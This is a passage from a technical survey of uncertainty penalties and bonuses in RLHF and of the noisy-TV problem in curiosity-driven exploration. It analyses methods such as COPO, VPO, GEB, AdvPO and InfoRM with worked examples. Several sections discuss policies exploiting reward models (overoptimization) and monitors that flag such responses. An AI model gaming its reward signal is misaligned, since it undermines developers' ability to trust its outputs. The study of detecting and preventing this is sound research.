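If the penalty worked only by marking the reward model's uncertain scores, the remaining scores should still be useful, and combining the scores with the penalty should beat the penalty alone. The combination did better by 0.8 points on GSM8K, but worse by 1.8 points on MATH-500 and 11.1 points on BIG-Bench Hard.

The penalty alone ignores the reward and picks the most typical response according to the predictor. At $N=1$ there is only one response, so all three methods have the same accuracy. On BIG-Bench Hard that accuracy can't be much above 17.3%, the reward model's best result at any $N$. The penalty alone reached 22.1% at $N=512$, so picking the most typical response was better than picking one at random. One plausible reason is that correct solutions resemble one another while mistakes vary, but there may be less interesting reasons.

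One such reason is formatting. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final number in a particular format at the end. Yu and colleagues note that most responses to easier problems contain the right answer but some ignore the format, and that the penalty filters these out. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a response about loads of laundry first among 1,000, although its answer was wrong and it lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it down to 996th. In another example, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted response from 976th to first.

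A few lines of code could check the format without measuring novelty. Yu and colleagues compared their method with several other ways of limiting best-of-N, such as softening the choice of the maximum, but not with a format check or a majority vote over the final answers. Either comparison would help show how much of the gain comes from recognizing unreliable scores.

The predictor's training data also make the penalty resemble a KL penalty more than a measure of the reward model's uncertainty. This reward model was trained on rated chatbot conversations, but Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on the language model's own answers to math questions, which they treat as a stand-in for those conversations. The penalty therefore measures how far an answer is from what the language model usually writes.

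### The theorem and its conditions

Yu and colleagues also prove that such a penalty can beat plain best-of-N. In their model, each response has normally distributed features, and its true quality is a weighted sum of only some of them. The learned reward weights those features correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant ones.

If the relevant and irrelevant parts of the learned reward vary equally, plain best-of-N obtains 71% of the true quality of the best available response, however large $N$ is. The predictor in the theorem trains only on inputs whose irrelevant features are zero. As in the two-weight example, its weights for those features never change, so its error measures the size of the irrelevant part of a response. With a strong enough penalty on this error, the expected loss in quality stays below a limit that does not depend on $N$. The quality of the best response grows roughly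 as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so the fraction lost shrinks to zero as $N$ grows.

This convergence can be extremely slow. Suppose ten irrelevant features have the same total weight as the relevant ones, all features vary equally, and the error measures the irrelevant part perfectly. The upper bound on the penalized loss is about 3.1 standard deviations of true quality. Plain best-of-N loses that much only when $N$ exceeds $10^{24}$. The penalized rule may do far better than this bound, but the theorem does not explain an improvement at $N=512$.

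The assumptions also differ from the experiments in ways that matter:

- The theorem concerns a random target, which did little for accuracy in practice.
- It uses the prediction error itself, while the experiments use its square.
- Its predictor trains on inputs without irrelevant features, while the real predictor trained on the language model's ordinary responses, including their irrelevant features.
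- Unfamiliar features never affect true quality, so the penalty cannot reject a response that is unusual because it is unusually good.

The experiments cover only questions with checkable answers, where reward models are least needed. Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety and alignment tasks but did not test this. They also chose among at most 512 responses from a fixed language model. Reinforcement learning changes the model and can move it toward responses that the original model would almost never have written in 512 attempts.

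## Bonuses and penalties in training language models on human preferences

Yu and colleagues kept the language model fixed and used their penalty only to choose among its finished answers. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses uncertainty during training. If developers have only a fixed set of comparisons, the method subtracts an uncertainty term from the estimated reward. If people can judge new responses during training, it uses the same kind of term as a bonus when choosing which responses to show them.

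### Comparisons reveal only differences

The term is an elliptical score, but Xiong and colleagues adapt it because people's choices between two responses depend only on the gap between the rewards. Adding 10 points to the reward of every response to a prompt would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. The matrix therefore adds up differences between the features of compared responses,

$$M=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{pairs}}\big(\phi(x,a_1)-\phi(x,a_2)\big)\big(\phi(x,a_1)-\phi(x,a_2)\big)^\top,$$

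and the score of a response is $\sqrt{(\phi-\nu)^\top M^{-1}(\phi-\nu)}$, where $\nu$ is a reference vector. Usually $\nu$ is the average feature vector of the responses of some available policy, such as the model that training starts from.

To see why the reference matters, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, with one-hot features and $\lambda=1$. People compare them $n$ times, which gives A these scores:

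| Comparisons of A and B | A without a reference ($\nu=0$) | A relative to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.01 |

Without a reference, the score never falls below 0.71, because however many comparisons there are, they can't show whether both rewards are high or both are low. A penalty based on this score would treat one of the best-tested responses in the dataset as largely unknown. If the reward is measured relative to B, the score falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, like a count-based penalty.

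Comparisons also become less informative as the gap between two rewards grows. People choose the response with the higher reward 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 points and 99.8% of the time when it is 6, so their choices hardly distinguish the two gaps. If rewards range from $-B$ to $B$, the number of new comparisons that Xiong and colleagues' online method needs is proportional to $(2+e^{B}+e^{-B})^2$. That factor is about 26 for $B=1$ and about 22,600 for $B=5$.

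### Penalizing each response or the whole policy

With fixed data, the penalty can take two forms. A per-response penalty scores each response and subtracts the score from its reward. A policy-average penalty averages the features of the responses the policy might generate, then scores that average.

Suppose a policy writes A and B with probability ½ each, nobody has ever compared either, $\lambda=1$ and $\nu=0$. Each response scores 1, so the per-response penalty averages 1. The average feature vector is (½, ½), so the policy-average penalty is $\sqrt{1/4+1/4}=0.71$. It is smaller because the errors in two separate estimates partly cancel when averaged. For a policy that spreads evenly over 100 unseen responses, the per-response penalty is still 1 and the policy-average penalty is 0.1. Xiong and colleagues point out that the policy-average penalty never exceeds the per-response penalty,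 which follows from Jensen's inequality.

The formulas also imply that the two forms push the policy in different directions. A policy can lower a policy-average penalty by spreading its choices over many unfamiliar responses, while a per-response penalty stays the same however the policy divides its choices among them. When used as a bonus, the policy-average form is largest if the policy always writes the same unseen response.

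For both forms of the penalty, Xiong and colleagues prove that the trained policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most about twice the penalty on that comparison policy. If $\nu$ is the average feature vector of the starting model, the policy-average penalty on the starting model is zero, so the trained policy should do at least as well as the starting model, however little the data cover, provided that the reward is linear in the features. The per-response penalty does not guarantee this, because individual responses still differ from their average. For example, if the starting model writes A and B equally often, each response receives a penalty of 0.71.

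The per-response penalty is easier to use, since standard reinforcement learning already uses one reward for each response. It is probably also safer if a single bad response does serious harm. If a policy produces one response that is far too long and another that is far too short, their average may look ordinary, and a policy-average penalty would then miss both. Under a linear reward, the overestimate for one response cancels the underestimate for the other on average, but reward models are not linear in every feature that matters.

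### Exploring with a second policy

When people can judge new responses, Xiong and colleagues use two policies. The main policy, which developers want to improve, maximizes the estimated reward minus a KL penalty, with no bonus. The second policy writes the other response in each comparison and is chosen to maximize uncertainty relative to the main policy. Its KL divergence from the main policy, multiplied by the weight of the KL penalty, may not exceed that uncertainty. The loss from trying unusual responses therefore falls mostly on the second policy.

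If the existing comparisons already cover good responses well, the second policy can be the reference policy. This case is realistic because the Llama 2 project started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected about 1.4 million more.

The uncertainty of a large network has no exact formula, so developers use substitutes for the second policy. They may take a model from another point in training, sample at a different temperature, or choose the best of $n$ responses. Choosing the best of $n$ keeps the second policy close to the main one, because its KL divergence is at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or 1.2 for eight responses, while reinforcement learning can produce divergences above 25. With Zephyr-SFT-7B as the starting model, Xiong and colleagues reached a win rate of 34.79% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an automatic judge compares a model's responses with reference responses.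 This result supports collecting new comparisons more strongly than it supports the uncertainty term, which the substitutes only imitate.

### A penalty without a reward model

The next few methods build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ (the weight written $\tau$ above):

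$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

Every policy therefore implies a reward for each response, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict the comparisons. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often, people prefer A 80% of the time, and $\beta=1$. The implied reward for A is then higher than the reward for B by $\ln 4\approx1.39$. The trained policy writes A 80% of the time.

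Xiong and colleagues add a penalty to DPO by treating the reward implied by the policy as the reward after the penalty is subtracted. That implied reward plus the penalty must then match the comparisons. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time, and A's penalty is 1 while B's is 0. An implied lead of 0.39 for A is enough to match that preference, so the policy writes A only about 60% of the time.

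The penalty added to DPO acts only on responses in the comparisons. Unlike standard RLHF, DPO on fixed data never generates new responses, so a response outside the data becomes less likely only if the network generalizes the penalty to it. Rezaeifar and colleagues moved their penalty to the next state's value because of a similar gap. DPO with a penalty probably has the same weakness, but this is an inference from the loss function.

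### Adding a pseudo-count to preference optimization

Count-based Online Preference Optimization (COPO), the method in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, adds a bonus to DPO and repeats four steps:

1. The current language model writes a new response to each prompt in the next portion of a dataset that already holds two responses per prompt.
2. A small ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters ranks the three responses, and the best and worst become a new comparison.
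3. A coin-flip network with two small hidden layers learns to estimate counts from the language model's last hidden state.
4. The language model trains on the DPO objective plus $\alpha$ times the average of $1/\sqrt{\hat N+\lambda}$ over its own responses, where $\hat N$ is the estimated count.

COPO's theory uses the policy-average score as the bonus and proves that total regret grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithms. To replace this score with counts, the paper uses a lemma stating that, for one-hot features, the score equals the average of $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$. The equality fails in the example of two unseen responses, where the score is 0.71 and the average is 1. It holds if a policy always gives the same response to a single prompt, but not if the policy mixes responses. The lemma also needs a matrix that sums the features of single responses, whereas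 COPO's matrix sums the differences between the features of compared responses. With differences and no reference vector, A's score stays above 0.7 no matter how often people compare it with B, while a count-based bonus goes to zero.

The mixing error is not serious for a bonus, because the per-response form is larger and so remains optimistic. But the regret proof covers the policy-average bonus, not the one COPO uses. If someone reversed the sign and used the lemma to justify a penalty, the penalty would be valid but could be many times larger than necessary.

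The experiments used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of single-turn conversations, with three rounds of training. On AlpacaEval 2, COPO's best length-controlled win rate (which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers) on the Zephyr model was 27.21%. The best rate for DPO, trained with the same kind of new comparisons but no bonus, was 22.19%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the third-round win rates were 35.54% for COPO and 33.17% for DPO. Average accuracy on six academic benchmarks barely changed on Llama 3, at 65.2% against 64.8%.

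The paper attributes the gains to better coverage of possible responses, but the timing does not fit this well. In the first round, COPO and DPO both train on comparisons that include responses from the starting model, so the bonus has not yet influenced the data. Yet COPO was already 5.9 points ahead on Zephyr after that round, and its lead then shrank to 5.1 and 4.7 points. On Llama 3 the lead was 2.8, 0.4 and 2.4 points over the three rounds. The first-round lead must therefore have come from the bonus changing the training objective itself, perhaps as a kind of regularization, or from tuning or chance.

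The strength of the bonus mattered too. On Llama 3, COPO reached 35.54% with $\alpha=0.1$, 34.82% with $\alpha=0.5$, and only 33.76% with $\alpha=0.01$, which was close to DPO.

In the last round on Zephyr, the average length of COPO's responses rose from 1,655 to 1,739 and its length-controlled win rate dropped slightly. The paper suggests that the bonus may encourage longer responses because they are novel compared with earlier ones. That would be false novelty if the added length gives people nothing they care about. However, DPO's responses also got longer, from 1,598 to 1,717 over the three rounds, so the bonus is not the only possible cause.

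### One objective with a sign switch

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid measuring uncertainty at all. Their method, VPO, changes how the reward is fitted. Let $J^*(r)$ be the highest value that any policy could reach if $r$ were the true reward, after the KL penalty. VPO picks the reward that minimizes

$$\text{misfit to the comparisons}\;-\;\text{sign}\cdot\alpha J^*(r),$$

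with sign = +1 when developers can collect new comparisons and −1 when the data are fixed. Where the comparisons determine the reward, the misfit term dominates. Where they leave it open, the optimistic version assumes that good responses are out there and the pessimistic version assumes that they are not.

The freedom to add a constant to all rewards would ruin this objective, because raising every reward by 10 raises $J^*$ by 10 at no cost in misfit. Cen and colleagues remove it by requiring the average reward under a fixed calibration policy to be zero. This does the same job as the reference vector. They then show that

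$$J^*(r)=-\beta\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the best policy for $r$ and $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is the calibration policy. VPO therefore needs only one extra term in the DPO loss.

Suppose the calibration and reference policies both write A and B equally often, and $\beta=1$. Then $J^*$ is 0 for a policy that does the same, 0.22 for one with an 80/20 split, and 0.83 for one with a 95/5 split. The optimistic version pushes the policy away from the calibration policy, toward a lopsided split, and the pessimistic version pulls it back to an even one. Here the pessimistic term is a KL penalty with the two policies in the reverse of their usual order.

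Cen and colleagues tested the pessimistic version on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one. They trained three language models of up to 13 billion parameters and evaluated them on 1,172 questions. DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 training steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady.

The optimistic version produced mixed results. On a summarization task with a larger language model as the judge, VPO's win rate fluctuated more than DPO's during training but ended higher. On AlpacaEval 2 with Zephyr, the length-controlled win rates were as follows:

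| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with new comparisons | 20.53 | 22.12 | 22.19 |
| VPO | 22.53 | 21.84 | 22.15 |
| COPO | 26.43 | 27.21 | 26.91 |

VPO was ahead of DPO after the first round and slightly behind it after the other two. VPO's best result beat DPO's best by 0.34 points, which is too little to show that optimism helped.

### Bonuses that vanish under a KL penalty

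In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove that adding $J^*(r)$ to the reward fit as a bonus yields the same policies as using no bonus, under the usual KL penalty. This is a reason to expect little from bonuses of this type.

The proof is short. With the best policy substituted in, the value is

$$J^*(r)=\beta\ln\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

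DPO writes the reward in terms of the policy, so $e^{r/\beta}$ becomes $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the sum of all the probabilities in $\pi$, which is 1, so its logarithm is 0. For the 80/20 policy, the average is ½ × 1.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 1.

But the same 80/20 policy had a $J^*$ of 0.22 in VPO. The two results differ only in the constant in the reward that comparisons do not determine. Li and colleagues' substitution drops $\beta\ln Z(x)$ from the reward, which sets $J^*$ to zero for every policy, whereas Cen and colleagues fix the constant with their calibration policy. So the proof does not apply to VPO as Cen and colleagues define it. Li and colleagues object to VPO's implementation, which replaces the calibration policy with rejected responses, whose average reward need not be zero.

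Other ways of measuring the distance from the reference policy have a worse problem. With forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the KL divergence, the intended bonus becomes the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under the reference policy. This is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it acts as a penalty that pulls the policy back toward the reference. In the two-response example it is 0 for an even split and −0.22 for 80/20. VPO uses the same term as its penalty for fixed data when the calibration and reference policies coincide. Li and colleagues prove that the pull toward the reference policy occurs for a broad family of such distances.

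They propose that any bonus should raise the probability of a response more, or lower it less, the rarer the response was under earlier policies. In practice, they use the reference model in place of those policies. Under the usual KL penalty, their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) is the average of $u(\pi(y\mid x))$ over responses from the reference model, where $u$ is a decreasing function such as $-\pi$ or $1/\pi$.

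For example, suppose the reference model writes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the bonus is $u=-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the reference model's probability of the response. A policy that copies the reference model gets an average bonus of −(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = −0.68. An even split gets −0.50, and a policy that writes B 80% of the time gets −0.32. The bonus grows as the policy moves toward the rarer response.

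GEB measures how rare a response is under a model, not how few comparisons people have made of similar responses, so it works more like a KL penalty with its sign reversed than like a count-based bonus. It would push toward B even if people had already judged many responses like it.

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B-SFT for three rounds, using preferences from another reward model. Under the usual KL penalty, DPO on Mistral had a win rate of 78.42% against the starting model, and three versions of GEB had win rates of 79.71% to 81.00%. On Llama 3, DPO had 73.11% and GEB had 74.34% to 74.98%. The bonus that is constant according to the proof gave exactly the same results as DPO. VPO roughly matched DPO on Mistral and was 1.5 points behind on Llama 3. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO scored 25.72%, and the three versions of GEB scored 28.27%, 26.10% and 24.90%.

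Li and colleagues also report more diverse responses, but the differences are tiny. The share of distinct four-word sequences, for instance, was 0.8418 for DPO and between 0.8420 and 0.8448 for GEB. (They also restricted the bonus to rejected responses, so that it would not lower the probability of preferred ones.)

A math experiment gives better evidence. Li and colleagues took about 17,000 problems and removed the 5,000 or so that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. That left problems whose correct answers the model rarely writes, which are the ones where exploration should matter most. A program checked the answers. They then measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct:

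| Test | DPO | Three versions of GEB |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.80 | 92.80–93.00 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.78 | 64.59–65.78 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.23 | 28.23–29.48 |

The gains are largest on the hardest tests. Success in 16 attempts depends on variety as well as skill, so the advantage might be smaller for a user who asks only once.

### A penalty on the policy's average features

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) introduces Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO), which implements a policy-average penalty. Earlier penalties for RLHF came mostly from ensembles. One method trains five reward models and subtracts the variance of their scores, but it must keep all five in memory. AdvPO needs only the last layer of one reward model. That layer computes the reward as $\hat w^\top e(x,y)$,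 where $e$ is the network's summary of the prompt and response and $\hat w$ is a vector of learned weights.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the true weights lie within a known region around $\hat w$, with $\|w-\hat w\|_M\le b$, and train the policy against the worst weights in that region. Let $g$ be the average of $e$ over the policy's responses minus its average over a set of reference responses, such as good answers by human annotators. The smallest advantage over the reference responses that the region allows is

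$$\min_w\, w^\top g=\hat w^\top g-b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}.$$

The last term is Xiong and colleagues' policy-average penalty, with the reference responses supplying $\nu$.

To train with reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues split this penalty into a separate charge for each response, and some of the charges are negative. For the same unseen responses A and B, with $M=I$ and $b=1$, suppose the reference responses are half A and half B and the policy currently writes A 80% of the time. Then $g=(0.3,-0.3)$, the total penalty is 0.42, and the charges are 0.71 for A and −0.71 for B. The policy earns extra reward for writing B, although nobody has rated it, because B brings the average back toward the reference. A penalty computed for each response on its own would never add reward.

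AdvPO's matrix $M$ adds up the features of single responses rather than differences between pairs. Suppose the features are one-hot, and people have compared A with B 100 times and C with D 100 times, all for the same prompt, but never A with C. The single-response matrix gives an uncertainty of 0.14 for A relative to C, because both responses appear often in the data. The matrix of differences gives 1.00, which is more accurate, since nothing in the data links the two pairs. Real features overlap, which should reduce this underestimate, and the example is a deduction from the formulas.

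Zhang and colleagues derive the uncertainty estimate for infinitely wide networks. In a test with a known true reward, they found that the estimate tracked the gap between true and estimated rewards and gave a signal of overoptimization. They also report that AdvPO reduced overoptimization on a dialogue dataset and a summarization dataset, and did better than standard reinforcement learning and earlier uncertainty penalties in human-assisted evaluation.

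### Distance from ordinary responses

A penalty computed from a reward model's features depends on which features the model has learned. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model, InfoRM, to discard irrelevant features such as length. InfoRM compresses each response into a compact internal representation, and its training favors representations that predict human preferences and penalizes any other information they carry about the response.

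Miao and colleagues then looked at where responses fall in this compressed space, with GPT-4 identifying the ones that exploit the reward model. Across four language models and 15 datasets, such responses lay far from those of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, the one that reinforcement learning starts from. Normal responses from the trained model stayed close. The penalty is based on the Mahalanobis distance

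$$\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)},$$

where $z$ is the summary of a response, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the SFT model's summaries.

The Mahalanobis distance resembles an elliptical score, but it uses $\Sigma$, an average over the data, where the elliptical score uses $M$, a sum. Suppose the SFT model's responses have mean 0 and standard deviation 2 in a single feature, and a new response has the value 6. Its Mahalanobis distance is 3 whether $\Sigma$ was computed from 100 responses or 10,000. An elliptical score without a reference vector would fall from 0.30 with 100 responses to 0.03 with 10,000. The Mahalanobis distance therefore measures how unusual a response is, not how little data there is. If people later rate many unusual responses highly, the penalty does not shrink unless someone updates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

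Compression should help here because the penalty and the reward depend on the same summary. If InfoRM discards a feature, the language model cannot exploit it to raise its score, so changes in that feature need no penalty. A KL penalty discourages any change in wording, even one that doesn't affect the reward. But if people turn out to care about something that did not matter in the original comparisons, neither the reward nor InfoRM's penalty will reflect it.

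Miao and colleagues also use the distance to monitor training. If the summaries follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so a program can calculate how unlikely each response is and flag those with a probability below a threshold such as 1%. At that threshold, about 1% of the SFT model's own responses should be flagged, and a much higher share during training suggests that the policy is exploiting the reward model. Developers can use this share to stop training early or to tune its settings. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, Miao and colleagues found that InfoRM consistently improved on a standard reward model and that the distance penalty improved the results further.

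A high share of flagged responses may not indicate exploitation, because an unusually good response can also differ greatly from what the SFT model writes. The penalty would discourage that response too.

### When optimism and pessimism are not mirror images

VPO and the elliptical methods treat optimism and pessimism as the same correction with opposite signs. Under a KL penalty, that holds only if the uncertainty about the reward is symmetric. Let $r$ now stand for an uncertain reward, with a range of possible values. The optimistic and pessimistic versions of it are

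$$r_+=\beta\ln\mathbb E\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],\qquad r_-=-\beta\ln\mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Take a response that is probably good but might be terrible, with a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −4 with probability 0.1. The mean is 0.50. With $\beta=2$, the optimistic value is

$$2\ln\big(0.9\,e^{0.5}+0.1\,e^{-2}\big)=0.81,$$

and the pessimistic value is

$$-2\ln\big(0.9\,e^{-0.5}+0.1\,e^{2}\big)=-0.50.$$

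Optimism raises the mean by 0.31, and pessimism lowers it by 1.00.

Both formulas average the factor by which the reward changes a response's probability. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of a response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. In the example, the multiplier is 1.65 with probability 0.9 and 0.14 with probability 0.1. The optimistic formula uses the ordinary average of the multipliers, which is 1.50. The pessimistic formula uses their harmonic mean, 0.78, which small values dominate. Using the mean reward gives a multiplier of 1.28. Before rescaling, the optimistic formula therefore raises the response's probability and the pessimistic formula lowers it, even though both use the same odds.

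For large $\beta$, both formulas are approximately

$$r_\pm\approx\mu\pm\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa}{6\beta^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\kappa$ the average of $(r-\mu)^3$, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. The variance term changes sign and the lopsidedness term does not. In the example $\sigma^2=2.25$ and $\kappa=-9$, so the variance contributes ±0.56 and the lopsidedness lowers both values by 0.38. If the distribution is symmetric, $\kappa$ is zero, and the exact rise and fall are equal as well. For a normal distribution only the first two terms remain, and the pessimistic version is the adjusted reward $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ from *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

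The asymmetry grows as the KL penalty gets weaker:

| $\beta$ | Optimism | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| 2 | +0.31 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | +0.45 | −3.35 |

With a very small $\beta$, the optimistic value approaches the best case, 0.50 above the mean, and the pessimistic value approaches the worst case, 4.50 below it. The pattern reverses for a response that is probably mediocre but might be excellent. If its reward is 0 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, then at $\beta=2$ optimism adds 1.00 to the mean and pessimism subtracts 0.31.

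Counts, elliptical scores and the standard deviation of an ensemble each produce a single width, which a program adds as a bonus or subtracts as a penalty. For the probably good response, a width that suits the bonus would be about a third of the width the penalty needs. Developers who tune a bonus coefficient online, where they can see the results, should therefore not expect it to work for a penalty. This follows from the formulas and has no direct experimental test here.

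Ensembles can also miss rare disasters. Suppose each of five reward models independently has a 10% chance of scoring a response −4 and otherwise scores it 1. With probability $0.9^5$, or 59%, all five score it 1, so the measured variance is zero and the response gets no penalty.

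## Attraction to noise, and what it becomes under a penalty

Five reward models can agree by luck and hide a real risk. Other novelty measures have the opposite problem and stay high where there is nothing left to learn. This is the noisy TV problem, which researchers have studied for much longer with novelty added to the reward as a bonus than with novelty subtracted as a penalty.

### A television in the maze

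In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), attraction to noise appeared as soon as researchers tried this in random environments, and Schmidhuber's first remedy was to reward only errors that shrink over time.

Suppose a television has 30 channels, and pressing a button switches to one of them at random. An agent with a perfect model of the television still assigns each channel a probability of 1/30, so its surprise at every press is $\ln 30 \approx 3.4$. A new corridor might surprise the agent by 2.3 on the first visit, 0.7 on the second, and almost nothing after that. If the agent's bonus equals its surprise and is discounted by 0.99 per step, the bonuses from pressing the button forever add up to about 340, far more than the agent can get from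 any corridor.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built this television in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They had not seen the problem when they trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, mostly Atari games. They then tested agents in a 3D maze with nine rooms and a single reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. The agent never found the reward without a bonus, but usually learned to reach it every time with a prediction-error bonus. Adding a television and an action that changes the channel slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently after long training.

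One of the two bonuses tested should, in principle, be unaffected by some kinds of noise. It measures prediction error on features from a network that learns to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. This training doesn't lead the network to represent leaves moving in the wind, because they carry no information about what the agent did. But the agent changes the channel by pressing a button, so a change on the screen reveals its action, and the features represent that change.

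Burda and colleagues also point out that a predictable environment can trap an agent in the same way if the model is too simple or the agent sees only part of the situation.

### Random outcomes and endless new inputs

A television can attract an agent in two ways. Its next image may be impossible to predict, which keeps prediction error high. It may also show images the agent has never seen, which keeps novelty high even if the bonus doesn't depend on predicting the future.

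RND's fixed target removes the attraction to unpredictable next states, but not the attraction to new images. If the television keeps showing new static, RND's error on each image falls only to the extent that training on earlier static generalizes to it. In the maze used in *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carries the television with it and can watch it at any time. RND's bonus was highest when the agent watched television, and RND did no better than an agent trained without a bonus. Oh, Kim and Kim (2024), in *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, also report that both RND and bonuses based on predicting the next state are vulnerable to a noisy television.

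Exact counts share RND's weakness in a purer form. After 3,000 presses on a television with 30 channels, the agent has seen each channel about 100 times, so the bonus is down to 0.1. If the television shows static that never repeats, every image has a count of one and the bonus stays at 1. Researchers have found that count-based agents reliably avoid noisy televisions in small grid worlds, but those worlds have too few states for every image to be new.

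The elliptical bonus should avoid both routes if its features stay fixed. Suppose a network maps each image of static to a vector of length 1, and these vectors spread evenly over 256 directions. After $N$ images, each direction has received about $N/256$ images' worth of data, so the bonus is roughly $\sqrt{256/N}$, or 0.1 after 25,600 images. It shrinks even though the television keeps showing new images, because their vectors span only those 256 directions.

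Information gain rewards the agent for how much an observation reduces its uncertainty about the rules of the environment. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove that such bonuses also go to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain of those rules. They warn that a bonus that mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may never shrink.

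| Bonus | 30 channels at random | Static that never repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next image | Never fades | Never fades |
| Exact count of images | Fades | Never fades |
| RND | Fades if the predictor can learn 30 images | Fades only if old static helps with new static |
| Elliptical score, fixed features | Fades | Fades |
| Information gain | Fades | Fades |

Apart from the experiments on RND and prediction error, these entries follow from the formulas.

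### A count bonus that prefers a random display

A count-based bonus that fades can still favor noise for as long as training lasts. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* for a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the first observation reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and the machine's display then stays blank. In play mode, the display keeps showing random outputs and never reveals whether the alarm will ring. If the alarm rings, the agent hears it in either mode. The agent knows the odds of the random outputs in advance, so watching them teaches it nothing.

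There are only four possible observations, labeled 0 to 3, so the supply of new inputs is limited. The bonus is a pseudo-count bonus like the one Bellemare and colleagues introduced. With the simple density model in this proof, a label that has appeared $n$ times earns a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ the next time it appears. The total bonus from a label that appears $n$ times, $S(n)$, is therefore the same sum that bounded the regret of count-based exploration, and it lies between $2\sqrt{n+1}-2$ and $2\sqrt n$.

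This total rewards variety. A hundred appearances of one label pay 18.6, while fifty appearances each of two labels pay 25.5. After inspection, almost every observation is a blank or a silent alarm, and both have the label 0. At most two observations in the whole history have another label, namely the initial answer and a single ring. Over $H$ steps, inspection therefore earns at most

$$S(H)+2\le 2\sqrt H+2.$$

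In play mode, the agent can press a button that makes the display show only 2s and 3s. About half of its observations then have those labels and nearly all the others are 0, which earns at least $2\sqrt{2H-4}-4$. For $H=64$ the two limits are 18.0 and 18.3, and for $H=10{,}000$ they are 202 and 279. For every horizon of 64 steps or more, a policy that maximizes this bonus always skips the inspection. (The number 64 is convenient for the proof and is not the exact point where the preference changes.)

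The inspecting agent loses nothing if its display is blank, because it could generate equivalent outputs with its own random numbers. An agent that skips inspection cannot make up for it later. However long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring tomorrow or never ring.

Viteri and colleagues add that the preference disappears if the horizon is infinite, because every policy then earns an infinite total bonus and an average bonus of zero. A bonus for surprise makes the agent skip the inspection at every discount below 1, while information gain makes it inspect at every such discount and every finite horizon. These results assume that the agent maximizes the bonus perfectly, receives no other reward, and cannot undo its first choice. An agent that could restart the machine might inspect it on another attempt.

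If the same pseudo-count bonus were a penalty, the agent would inspect. Over 10,000 steps, inspecting would incur a total penalty of at most 202, while even the least varied way of using the display would incur about 270. The agent would make the informative choice only because a blank display is monotonous. This follows from the formula and is not a result in the paper.

### The same fault with a minus sign

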